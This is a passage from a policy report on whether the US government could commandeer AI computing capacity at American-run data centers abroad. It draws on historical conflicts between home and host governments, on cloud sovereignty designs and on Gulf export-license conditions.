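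Bahrain's law puts a foreign customer's data under the law of the customer's home country. That country's courts and authorities can order the provider to disclose or preserve the data, and Bahrain's courts can help enforce the order. The law apparently applies only to countries that Bahrain's government designates. Even for those countries, it would not let the United States displace another customer's work. If the German carmaker rented chips in Bahrain, its data would come under German law even though the cloud company is American.

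Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025, describes three types of site. A private hub would be for a foreign government's exclusive use, much like Estonia's. A virtual hub would be a data center where an approved foreign country's law governed customers' data, as in Bahrain. In an extended hub, a company would serve customers under the law of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia.

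The extended hub comes closest to admitting an order for compute. If the United States were the foreign country and the agreement covered emergency laws, Saudi law might no longer block an American rated order. But the Defense Production Act would still have to apply there under US law, which a host's consent does not settle. In 1948 the Supreme Court applied a federal wage law to an American military base on leased land in Bermuda because that law covered US "possessions". The next year it held that a leased base in Newfoundland was a "foreign country" under a law on claims against the government. Congress would do better to state in the Act whether it covers such sites.

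The three arrangements would also differ in how reliable they are in a crisis. Bahrain could change its law the same week it wanted the machines for itself, and Saudi Arabia could do the same wherever it had not signed an agreement. Luxembourg, by contrast, would have to break a treaty with a fellow EU and NATO member to seize Estonia's servers.

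## What happened when home and host governments gave opposite orders

There seems to have been no public dispute in which two governments gave a company opposite orders about computing time. The closest cases are disputes over truck trailers, gas compressors, bank deposits, emails and face masks, and the United States was the home state in each. A company that quietly obeyed one government, or paid a customer to cancel, usually left no record. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how open conflicts end than of how often conflicts occur.

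### Fruehauf in France, 1965

In the 1960s, the US embargo on China covered foreign companies that Americans controlled. Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker with American majority owners, had agreed to supply trailers to the French truck company Berliet, which planned to export them to China. When US officials objected in January 1965, Fruehauf's international arm told the French subsidiary to cancel the contract. The subsidiary asked Berliet to release it, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue.

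The subsidiary's French directors went to court, so the French government did not need to give an order. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the commercial court found that Berliet accounted for 40% of the subsidiary's exports. Canceling the contract could cost more than 5 million francs in damages, and more than 600 employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. In February the court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the contract.

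The American directors argued that the court should not overrule a company's majority owners. They lost their appeal in May, less than five months after the American order. The administrator carried out the contract, and the US Treasury reportedly accepted that the parent had lost control of its subsidiary and did not punish the parent.

An Irish court might find it harder to justify taking over the Dublin data center. The French judges were protecting a company whose survival was in doubt, while losing one German carmaker's business for a month would hardly threaten a large cloud company's subsidiary. The carmaker would do better to ask the court to enforce its contract.

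### Dresser and the Soviet pipeline, 1982

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment for a gas pipeline to Western Europe. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licenses. The extended ban covered Dresser France, which belonged almost entirely to Dresser Industries of Dallas and had a contract to supply 21 compressors.

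*Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a report to Congress, shows that France had a large stake in the pipeline, having agreed to buy 8 billion cubic meters of Soviet gas a year for 25 years. On July 22 the French government told its companies to honor their contracts. In August the industry minister wrote to four of them, including Dresser France, asking them to comply. A French diplomat then warned the State Department that France would requisition Dresser France's services if the company refused, according to a cable in *France (07/28/1982-08/31/1982)*, a file of declassified documents at the Reagan Library. The diplomat described requisition as a legal order with penalties, not a takeover.

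The government issued the requisition on August 23 under a 1959 law that allowed requisitions "when it is necessary to assure the needs of the country". The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982) reported that French opposition politicians questioned whether the order was legal. But a French lawyer advising the US embassy thought an appeal could take years. He also doubted that a court would suspend the order in the meantime, since a manufacturer could hardly claim that making its own product did it irreversible damage.

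Dresser had at first obeyed Washington and told its subsidiary to stop work. On August 11 the subsidiary forbade its shipping agent in Le Havre to send the three compressors that were ready, but after the requisition it released them. The freighter *Borodine* sailed on August 26, after a three-day delay while diplomats tried to avoid a confrontation. The French industry minister had taken legal responsibility for the company's actions, according to Papers Past's *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a newspaper report from that week.

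The US government suspected that Dresser had wanted France to override the US order, and in court it accused the company of encouraging the requisition. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) recounts that the government also pointed to testimony that an executive in charge of Dresser's compressor business had the authority to make the French subsidiary obey or disobey the requisition. The courts never settled the matter. A cloud company that would rather keep its German customer than please Washington might have the same reason to welcome an order from Dublin.

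Two hours after the ship left, the Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American goods and technology, and got it the same day. According to several later accounts, the subsidiary also lost access to technical data on a company computer in Pittsburgh. The penalty could hurt its other business but could not bring back the compressors, and Dresser France said it already had all the American technology it needed for the Soviet contract.

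Other allies resisted too. In early August, Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to order four companies to fulfill their Soviet contracts, and one of them, John Brown, shipped six turbines in September. Italian and West German companies also delivered equipment. The US punished the companies but soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas technology.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, just under five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a plan for trade with the Soviet bloc. President Mitterrand denied that France was a party to any such agreement, according to Papers Past's *France remains apart from gasline accord*, a Reuters report from that week. American judges had refused to block the penalties but had not decided whether the president could regulate a French subsidiary, and the withdrawal left that question open.

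### The Sensor ruling in the Netherlands

The same American ban led to a dispute in the Netherlands. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell seismic equipment to a French buyer, which intended it for the Soviet Union. Sensor said the ban prevented it from delivering.

The Dutch government issued no order, but the buyer sued in a court in The Hague under a fast procedure for urgent disputes. On September 17, 1982, three months after Reagan extended the ban, the court ordered Sensor to deliver the equipment or pay a daily penalty (*Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*).

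The court held that international law did not give the US president authority over Sensor. Sensor was a Dutch company because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, regardless of who owned it. The US also could not rely on its right to protect itself. According to Appleton's summary of the ruling, that right applies to an American subsidiary abroad only when national security or creditworthiness is at stake.

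The Dutch case is the closest to the dispute that might arise in Dublin. The carmaker, like the French buyer, would have a contract with a local subsidiary and would want a local court to enforce it despite an American order. But the United States would have a better security argument if its hospitals were under attack than it had over a gas pipeline. The carmaker could still answer that neither it nor the Irish subsidiary had attacked anyone. Either way, an Irish court would be free to disagree with the Dutch one.

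### A Libyan bank's deposits in London, 1986–87

The state-owned Libyan Arab Foreign Bank kept an account at the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank. On January 7, 1986, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Bankers Trust's chairman to report any unusual Libyan transfers. The next day, the US froze the Libyan government's property, including deposits at American banks' foreign branches. Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co* gives the time of the order as 4:10 p.m. Bankers Trust should have moved about $161 million from New York to London shortly after 2:00 that afternoon, but had not done so.

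Britain had no freeze of its own and did not order Bankers Trust to pay. The Libyan bank asked for its money in April, July and December 1986. Bankers Trust refused each time, citing the US sanctions, and the Libyan bank sued it in London.

In September 1987, twenty months after the freeze, the English High Court ordered Bankers Trust to pay almost $300 million, including the money that should have left New York before the freeze. The US Treasury then licensed the payment, so the bank could comply without breaking American law.

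Bankers Trust had argued that such a large dollar payment had to pass through New York, where it was illegal. The judge disagreed, because the bank could in principle pay in banknotes in London. *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, a commentary on the case, therefore calls the "humble banknote" the key to the Libyan bank's success.

If a cloud company could keep the carmaker's machines running only by sending commands from Seattle, and the US government forbade it to send them, the company could argue that performance required an illegal act in the United States. Under this reasoning, it would have a better excuse than Bankers Trust had. The excuse would fail if staff in Dublin could run the site on their own.

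### Microsoft's servers in Dublin, 2013–18

In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer whom investigators linked to drug trafficking. The emails were stored in a Dublin data center run by an Irish subsidiary of Microsoft. Microsoft staff in the United States could retrieve them without help from anyone in Ireland.

Ireland told the American courts that it did not accept any infringement of its sovereignty, and that it would consider a request under the treaty under which the two countries help with each other's criminal investigations. It neither forbade Microsoft to comply nor gave it permission to.

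Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails. It accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the law behind the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad, even though Microsoft could retrieve it from the United States.

The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a large spending bill. The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data they control, wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant under the act. In April, the Supreme Court dismissed the case, by then four years and four months old, because there was nothing left to decide.

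The CLOUD Act covers emails, files and records about customers. It does not require a provider to free up chips or run a job, so it would not help the US government get the carmaker's computing time. But it does show that Congress can extend a law abroad fairly quickly once it decides to. If Congress amended the Defense Production Act in the same way, an American court would have little difficulty applying it to a cloud company's foreign sites. An Irish court could still stop the subsidiary from complying.

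### 3M's masks, April 2020

On April 2, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the White House invoked the Defense Production Act to put the government's orders for N95 masks ahead of 3M's other business. 3M (2020) said the next day that the White House had also asked it to supply more masks from its overseas plants and to stop sending American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. Press reports at the time said the White House was seeking about 10 million masks made in Singapore.

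China allowed 3M to export 10 million masks to the United States. Canada, which would have lost supplies, objected publicly to the proposed export limits. There seems to be no public record that Singapore agreed to send its masks to the United States or that they arrived.

3M agreed to import more masks but resisted the export limits. It warned that hospitals in Canada and Latin America depended on it, and that other countries would probably retaliate, which could leave the United States with fewer masks than before.

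3M and the US government settled on April 6, four days after the order, and President Trump said that "the 3M saga ends very happily" (Sink and Fabian, 2020). 3M (2020) announced that it would import 166.5 million masks into the United States over three months, mostly from its factory in China, and keep supplying Canada and Latin America. The US government promised to help remove export and regulatory restrictions.

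The announcement is evidence of a deal, but it doesn't confirm that 3M delivered the masks. If 3M carried out the plan, it imported 55.5 million masks a month, compared with the 35 million a month it was making in the United States. Imports would then have been about three-fifths of the total. They depended on both 3M's cooperation and China's permission. The Defense Production Act gave the White House bargaining power over 3M at home, but no authority over the Chinese factory.

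### Why the host countries usually won

| Case | What Washington wanted | What happened | Time from the US demand to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruehauf | Cancel a sale | A French court's administrator completed it | Under five months |
| Dresser | Stop a shipment | It left under a French requisition | Ten weeks to the shipment, five months to the US withdrawal |
| Sensor | Stop a delivery | A Dutch court ordered it | Three months |
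| Bankers Trust | Freeze deposits | An English court ordered payment | Twenty months |
| Microsoft | Obtain emails | Congress changed the law | Four years and four months |
| 3M | Obtain foreign masks and limit exports | 3M agreed to import masks but kept exporting | Four days |

In the first four cases, the US tried denial, which is normally easier than direction, and still failed. An order to run a job in Dublin would be direction. The US directed foreign production only in the 3M case, where the company agreed and had China's permission.

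Physical possession mattered most for the trailers and compressors. The goods and the workers who could finish and ship them were in France, so a French order was enough to get them delivered. Washington could punish Dresser afterward, but it had no one in Le Havre to take the compressors off the ship. Microsoft's emails were in Ireland, but the company could copy them from the United States, so their location mattered only until Congress changed the law.

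Separate incorporation strengthened the host's legal position but did not decide every case. The Dutch court relied on it in the Sensor ruling. *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983), a note on the American case, cites a treaty under which the United States treats companies formed under French law as French, and vice versa. But the English court ordered Bankers Trust to pay even though its London branch was part of the New York bank rather than a separate company. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary did not protect the emails once Congress had changed the law.

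The United States also had to consider its alliances. It could have kept the full penalties on European companies in 1982, but no ally supported the embargo. The European Community (1982) formally objected on August 12, after its foreign ministers had said the extended ban violated international law. The Reagan administration softened its penalties within two weeks of imposing them, partly to avoid a serious rift with Europe. An American government asking Ireland for help with a cyberattack would have the same reason to avoid a dispute over 8,000 chips.

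A host government is less likely to resist when it has little at stake. France had gas supplies, jobs and large contracts to protect, while Ireland had no comparable interest in one suspect's emails. Ireland might also sympathize with American hospitals after the 2021 attack on its own health service. If Ireland did nothing, the carmaker would have to bring its own case, as the buyer did in the Netherlands.

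### Computing work moves faster than compressors

The compressors sat in Le Havre for two weeks after Dresser forbade their shipment, which gave ministers, diplomats and judges time to act. A cloud company in Seattle could pause the carmaker's work and start the US government's in minutes, so the American job could already be running by the time an Irish judge heard about it.

But the chips would still be in Ireland, and the job would need them for a month. If a court ordered the company to restore the carmaker's service after a week, and the company obeyed, the US government would have had about 1.3 million of the 5.8 million chip-hours it wanted. It would still have the details of any software flaws found in that week, since nobody could take back results that had already left Ireland. The US government should therefore run the most urgent checks first.

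A court might well act within a week. Irish courts can hear an urgent application for an injunction the same day. The timing of the older cases depended on deadlines and appeals, so it is a poor guide to how fast a host country can move. The French government took more than two months to requisition Dresser's services, but it had no need to hurry before the compressors were due. A French diplomat told the State Department that delivery dates were the only reason for choosing Dresser.

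Computing is also easier to replace. Berliet wanted particular trailers, and the Soviet buyers wanted particular compressors, but the carmaker may not care whether its work runs in Dublin or Frankfurt. If the cloud company has suitable chips free elsewhere, it can move the carmaker's work there and satisfy everyone. The old conflicts are a better guide to a crisis when chips are scarce everywhere.

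The host may also have a harder time than France did. When France requisitioned Dresser's services, three compressors were finished and the workers knew how to make the rest. An Irish court could order the subsidiary to resume the carmaker's work on the chips, but if only engineers in Seattle could do that, the parent would have to cooperate for the order to work.

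## Whether an operator can redirect a foreign site from home

A US order might depend on staff in Dublin, just as an Irish court order might depend on engineers in Seattle. In an ordinary foreign region of an American cloud, headquarters can probably reassign chips from one customer to another without help from staff at the site. But American companies now also sell clouds designed to keep running without headquarters, and headquarters can't easily redirect those remotely.

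### One command from Seattle to Dublin

Suppose the cloud company's managers tell an engineer in Seattle to clear the carmaker's 8,000 chips and start the government's model on them. The command goes through the company's identity system, control plane and scheduler to the machines. The staff in Dublin then have to keep the site running.

| Stage | Could Irish law stop it? | Could staff in Ireland stop it? | Could the carmaker's encryption keys stop it? |
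|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Only if a law required local approval of logins | Only if they had to approve logins | No |
| Control plane | Yes, if a court ordered the subsidiary to restore service and it could do so | Only if they ran the control plane | No |
| Scheduler | As above | Only if they ran the scheduler | No |
| Machines | As above | Yes, by disconnecting them | No, but they could delay the handover |
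| Running the site | Yes, a court could order a shutdown | Yes, by cutting the power or the network | No |

The identity system checks who the engineer is and what she may do. A careful operator would require a second person to approve a command this drastic, but that person could also be in Seattle. Parts of the identity system may be in the United States too. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*, a guide from the cloud vendor CloudZone, says that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used to run identity and billing for its regions worldwide from the United States. When AWS's Virginia region failed in October 2025, customers elsewhere had trouble changing their users' permissions.

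The control plane is the software through which an operator assigns, starts and stops work. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* calls it the cloud's "management layer". The engineer uses the control plane to cancel the carmaker's reservation. Operators routinely take chips back remotely. AWS, for example, rents out spare machines at a discount on the condition that it can reclaim them with two minutes' notice. The carmaker paid for a firm reservation, so the engineer would need authority to override it, but the technical step is much the same.

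The scheduler then decides which machines run the government's job. Some operators have their own software for this. CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company with two data centers in Britain, described its "orchestration layer" to MPs in February 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). A large tenant may instead rent whole machines and schedule its own work on them. If the carmaker does this, the operator in Seattle can't neatly pause its jobs and can only take the machines away.

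Encryption matters most at the machines, but it protects the carmaker's data better than its access to the chips. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company's own operators cannot access customers' work on its newer servers, and that NCC Group, a security firm, validated the design. An operator that can't read a machine's data can still shut the machine down. But it may be unable to save the carmaker's half-finished work, so it would have to either destroy that work or warn the carmaker and wait, which would give the carmaker time to call a lawyer.

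The job can start without any action by the technicians in Dublin. They would be needed to replace broken parts, but the job could run for quite a while without repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 8,000 chips would have about 115 interruptions in a month. Even if each one permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the job would lose only about a ninth of its chips by the end of the month. Refusing to make repairs would therefore do little harm, but a single technician could stop the job by disconnecting the network.

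### Four ways to set up a foreign site

All of this assumes an ordinary region that headquarters controls. Other arrangements put the administrator's powers in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who holds administrator access | If cut off from the American company | What a US order could still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary foreign region of a US cloud | The American company, including staff in the United States | Existing work mostly continues, but changes may fail | Cut off customers at once, or run a chosen job if the company cooperates |
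| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon employees who live in the EU | Should run indefinitely, according to AWS | Make Amazon press its German companies, or stop some support from the United States |
| Locally owned company running US software | The local company | Should keep running, but without updates | Stop updates and support |
| Disconnected installation | The customer or approved local staff | Already runs this way | Stop future updates and spare parts |

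The last column describes what is technically possible. An order would still need a legal basis, which the Defense Production Act probably does not provide abroad.

#### Ordinary regions with extra controls

The most detailed independent review of these products is Stanford University's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). It places ordinary regions with added "sovereignty controls" in the lowest of three tiers. The data stays in the country and customers can hold their own encryption keys, but the American company still owns and operates everything. Microsoft and AWS have promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an implicit admission that the controls leave customers exposed to American law.

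Microsoft has been tightening its controls over its own engineers. In 2025, its *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* said that only staff living in Europe would control remote access to European systems, with extra oversight whenever engineers elsewhere needed access. Under further controls added in October 2026, a European partner is to oversee the engineers' logins, and a record of those logins will show any tampering, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*.

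These controls might not stop the command from Seattle. They cover engineers who log in to customers' production systems, but the engineer in the Dublin example cancels a reservation in the company's own control plane. Overseeing a login also gives less protection than being able to refuse it. A European government that wanted protection from redirection would need to ask Microsoft about both points.

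#### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is separate from the rest of AWS, with its own accounts, billing and identity system. Only EU residents run it, and AWS plans to restrict those jobs to EU citizens eventually. A German parent company has three German subsidiaries, one of which owns the infrastructure. AWS says the cloud could operate indefinitely if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. To make that possible, European staff can use a copy of the source code without asking anyone in the United States, according to Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe*.

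Outside assessments accept much but not all of this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, which draws on an analyst's launch-day testing, calls the service a "tremendous advancement" but notes that Amazon in the United States still has overall control. CCS Insight advises buyers to test the claim that the service can run in isolation. AWS has hired an auditor to check its controls, but an audit of who has access wouldn't establish what Amazon can make its subsidiaries do. Meinhardt and colleagues consider the service's legal protection narrower than that of a locally owned cloud.

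If the Dublin site worked this way, the engineer in Seattle would fail at the first stage because her login would not be valid there. The US government would have to order Amazon to instruct its German company, whose European staff would have to do the job. Under German law, the owners of this type of company can normally give its managers binding instructions if those instructions are lawful, although AWS stresses that the managers must act in their own company's interests. The managers' best defense would be that displacing a customer for a foreign government was unlawful, but there is rather little European law on that point.

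The US government could also become a customer. AWS says the sovereign cloud is open to everyone and has no special sign-up requirements. But the government would get only the chips that were available. It would also have to prepare in advance, because work wouldn't move automatically from Virginia to Germany, and AWS tells customers to design network connections and logins separately for each isolated part of its cloud.

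#### Local owners and disconnected machines

In France, the defense company Thales is the majority owner of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's software. Bleu, a venture of French telecom and technology companies, runs one built on Microsoft's. heise online's *Sovereign by customer request* reports that Microsoft also counts a German partner cloud among its sovereign products. In these arrangements, the American company supplies the software but the local company holds administrator access, so Washington has no parent company it can order to act.

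It could still forbid Google or Microsoft from sending updates. The French machines would keep running at first, but going weeks without security fixes would be dangerous during a wave of cyberattacks. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) go further in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, arguing that companies selling software by subscription can "turn it off at the source". This is a general argument about subscriptions, not a test of these clouds, and it would apply to a French site only if the software had to check in with the vendor to keep working.

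A disconnected installation doesn't need a link to the vendor in daily use. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that Azure Local, a version of its cloud for customers' own buildings, could run this way. Its software for running AI models on site was due for general release in November and can also work fully offline. Microsoft's Hugh Milward was more cautious, telling the British MPs that month that Azure Local could run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". Meinhardt and colleagues also question how isolated such systems are, and warn that many European defense agencies may still be exposed to an American "kill switch".

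Even if these doubts are justified, a kill switch could only turn the machines off. To use the machines, an ally would have to ask the organization that owns them, which probably bought them for work it considers too important to interrupt.

### Three customers who lost access

In three recent disputes, Microsoft customers outside the United States lost access to its services.

The best-known case concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom President Trump sanctioned in February 2025. Khan then lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, according to an Associated Press report described in JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never suspended its services to the court itself. heise online's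 *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same distinction.

Milward later told the MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off. The company then apologized to Parliament for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence, according to a summary of The Register's reporting in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. It is therefore unclear who switched off the account, but there is little doubt that the American sanctions were the reason.

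In the second dispute, Microsoft acted without a government order. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. In September, Smith (2025) announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the company and its lawyers relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the unit's data. Encrypting the data would therefore not have kept the services running. The same document notes press reports that the Israelis planned to move the data to a competitor.

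The third customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian majority owners. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services later that month. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to tools it had fully paid for, and it sued Microsoft in Delhi (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Rediff (2025) reported that Microsoft cut Nayara off on a Monday and restored everything that Wednesday, before the judge heard the case. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about continuing the service (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). The sanctions came from neither the home state nor the host state, so an operator may also have to consider the laws of other places where it does business.

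None of these cases is an example of direction, because nobody put the machines to work for a government. The customers were also targets of the sanctions or of the company's own rules, while the German carmaker has done nothing wrong. The Israeli case suggests that a company could carry out the first half of the Dublin command, because Microsoft ended a customer's use of machines in another country. Whether a company would then hand the freed machines to a government is untested.

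### Submarine cables

The command from Seattle would almost certainly cross the Atlantic through a submarine cable, since cables carry nearly all data between continents. Ireland has several cables to North America and more to Britain, so losing one would mostly slow traffic down. Ships' anchors, fishing gear and other causes damage cables roughly 150 to 200 times a year worldwide. Repairs can be slow. After a break in November 2024, the cable between Finland and Germany was out of service for ten days.

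If the Dublin site lost all its links to the United States, work already on the chips would probably continue for a while, but the operator's staff in Seattle couldn't start anything new. At a site designed to run on its own, local staff could still start jobs for the Irish government. They could also do this for the American government if they already had the model and a way to send back the results. Commands and short reports are small enough to send by satellite.

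The hospital job itself needs surprisingly little bandwidth. The table uses illustrative sizes and assumes a steady connection of 100 gigabits per second.

| What crosses the cable | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 80 seconds |
| 100 million lines of hospital software | 4 gigabytes | Under a second |
| Everything the model writes in a day on 8,000 chips | 2.8 terabytes | Under 4 minutes |
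| Text for training a large model | 80 terabytes | Nearly 2 hours |
| The carmaker's driving videos | 50 petabytes | 46 days |

Running a model takes so little bandwidth because the model is sent over the cable only once, and after that only text goes back and forth. The third row is based on each chip generating 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that rate, all 8,000 chips together would produce about a quarter of a gigabit per second, which a fast home internet connection could carry.

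To train a model, an operator first has to move the training data to the chips, unless a copy is already nearby. Moving text is manageable, but video is much larger. Splitting one training run between Dublin and Virginia would be harder still, because the chips usually have to exchange large amounts of data every few seconds.

Bandwidth is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for the carmaker than for the government. If the carmaker is training a driving system and its only copy of the videos is in Dublin, moving them to Virginia over this connection would take longer than the government's month on the chips. A connection ten times as fast would cut the move to under five days. The cloud company should check where the data is before promising to run the carmaker's work elsewhere.

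### Protection for the host, less for its allies

Designs that protect a host country from being cut off also reduce the compute its allies can use without its agreement. If the Dublin site is an ordinary region, a willing company can give the US government access to all 10,000 chips from Seattle, and the Irish government may be unable to use any of them without the company's help. If an Irish company owns the site and has its own administrators, Ireland could run its own hospital software there even if the US government objected. The US government would get nothing unless the Irish agreed.

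The chips are still there, so the compute available to the two countries together doesn't have to fall. It may even rise in a crisis that damages cables, because local staff could keep using a site that operators in Seattle could no longer reach. But an American planner would be wrong to count the site as reachable because it runs Microsoft or Google software.

For now, most of the AI compute that American companies run abroad is probably in ordinary cloud regions. Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign clouds cost more and are more complicated to operate, which should slow their spread. The main reason to pay more for one is fear of being cut off. Each time an American company cuts off a foreign customer because of sanctions, other customers have more reason to buy a cloud that Washington can't redirect in an emergency.

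## Gulf data centers: export licenses, contracts and wartime damage

The US government has more influence over a foreign data center before the chips arrive than after. It would struggle to order a site in Abu Dhabi to run a particular job, but it can block exports of American chips to the site or ask for promises in exchange for allowing them. The Gulf states show what it can get this way, because they want large numbers of chips and have tried hard to satisfy Washington. The public promises mostly concern security, especially keeping China away from the machines, and none gives the US government a right to use the machines.

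### What an export license can require

When a shipment of AI chips needs a license, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and identifies the buyer and the expected users. The department reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions. The conditions might specify who operates the data center, how the operator protects it and which customers may use it. Conditions on customers matter because someone can rent a chip without taking delivery of it. Willfully breaking a condition can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and the company can lose access to American exports.

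The prospect of getting American chips can change a company's behavior before anyone issues an export license. G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi campus, agreed to remove the Chinese equipment it had used heavily, and its investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies. No American law would have let Washington order either step. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a partnership that the Biden administration supported, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an overview from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

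The conditions later became more formal. Inc. Arabia reported that G42 must run its American chips under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system that G42 built and US export officials approved. In February 2026, G42 announced plans for a further "assurance framework" to secure the chips, according to The National (2026). After a meeting in March, the State Department repeated that the UAE would keep its access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

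These conditions mainly serve denial, by keeping the wrong people off the machines. A license could in principle support direction too. Suppose the cloud company from the Dublin example wants to send 100,000 chips to Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department could require it to make 10,000 of them available to the US government at 48 hours' notice, and to warn customers of this possibility in their contracts. The Defense Production Act would not have to apply in Abu Dhabi, because the company would have accepted the obligation in exchange for the license.

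But the UAE could forbid the company to hand over the chips. Once the chips were installed, Washington could do little more than punish the company or hold back later shipments. A company expecting another 100,000 chips next year would therefore have a stronger reason to keep its promise than one that already had all it needed.

### The diffusion rule's limits on compute abroad

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control where American companies put their compute with the AI diffusion rule. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the rule's limits as a mix of relative shares and absolute caps. The shares applied to large cloud companies that obtained the rule's broadest authorization, which let them ship chips to most countries without a separate license for each shipment. An American company with this authorization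 would have had to observe three limits.

| Where the compute is | Limit | For a company with 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and 18 close allies and partners | At most 25% in total | At most 250,000 |
| In any one country outside that group | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

Ireland, Finland and Britain were among the 18, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia were not. Companies without one of the rule's special authorizations could together ship at most about 50,000 advanced chips to each country outside the group through 2027, not counting small orders.

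The rule's limits would have helped in an emergency, although it was not an emergency measure. Each of these companies would have kept at least half its compute in the United States, where Title I of the Defense Production Act clearly applies. No single government outside the group of 18 could have seized or shut down more than 7% of any one company's machines. The 50% minimum might have made little difference at first, because the United States already had about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. It would have mattered more if companies later wanted to build mainly abroad.

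The National reported that Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the restrictions, arguing that they would push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

Some of it apparently remained in the regulations more than a year later. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, mentions a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in certain places. The Bureau could therefore require licenses for many more countries fairly quickly by changing its enforcement policy. This would affect new shipments to Ireland, for example, but not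 the chips already there.

### The UAE and Saudi agreements

In the week that his administration abandoned the diffusion rule, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, the UAE agreement included plans for the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement consisted of deals between companies, worth more than $80 billion in total (Egan 2025).

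The UAE's annual quota would be ten times what the diffusion rule's basic country cap allowed over three years. If each chip were as powerful as Nvidia's GB300, which is roughly 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, a year's supply would equal about 1.25 million H100s, or around 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to press reports in May 2025, a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

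| Capacity | Owner | Operator | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus | G42 is building the site | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and others | First 200 MW planned for 2026 |
| Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | Microsoft owns the chips | Microsoft | Cloud customers | Running |
| Amazon's cloud in the UAE | Amazon | Amazon | Cloud customers | Partly running, after drone strikes |
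| Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia | Humain, which belongs mainly to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Humain, with American partners | xAI is one planned customer | No firm public figure |

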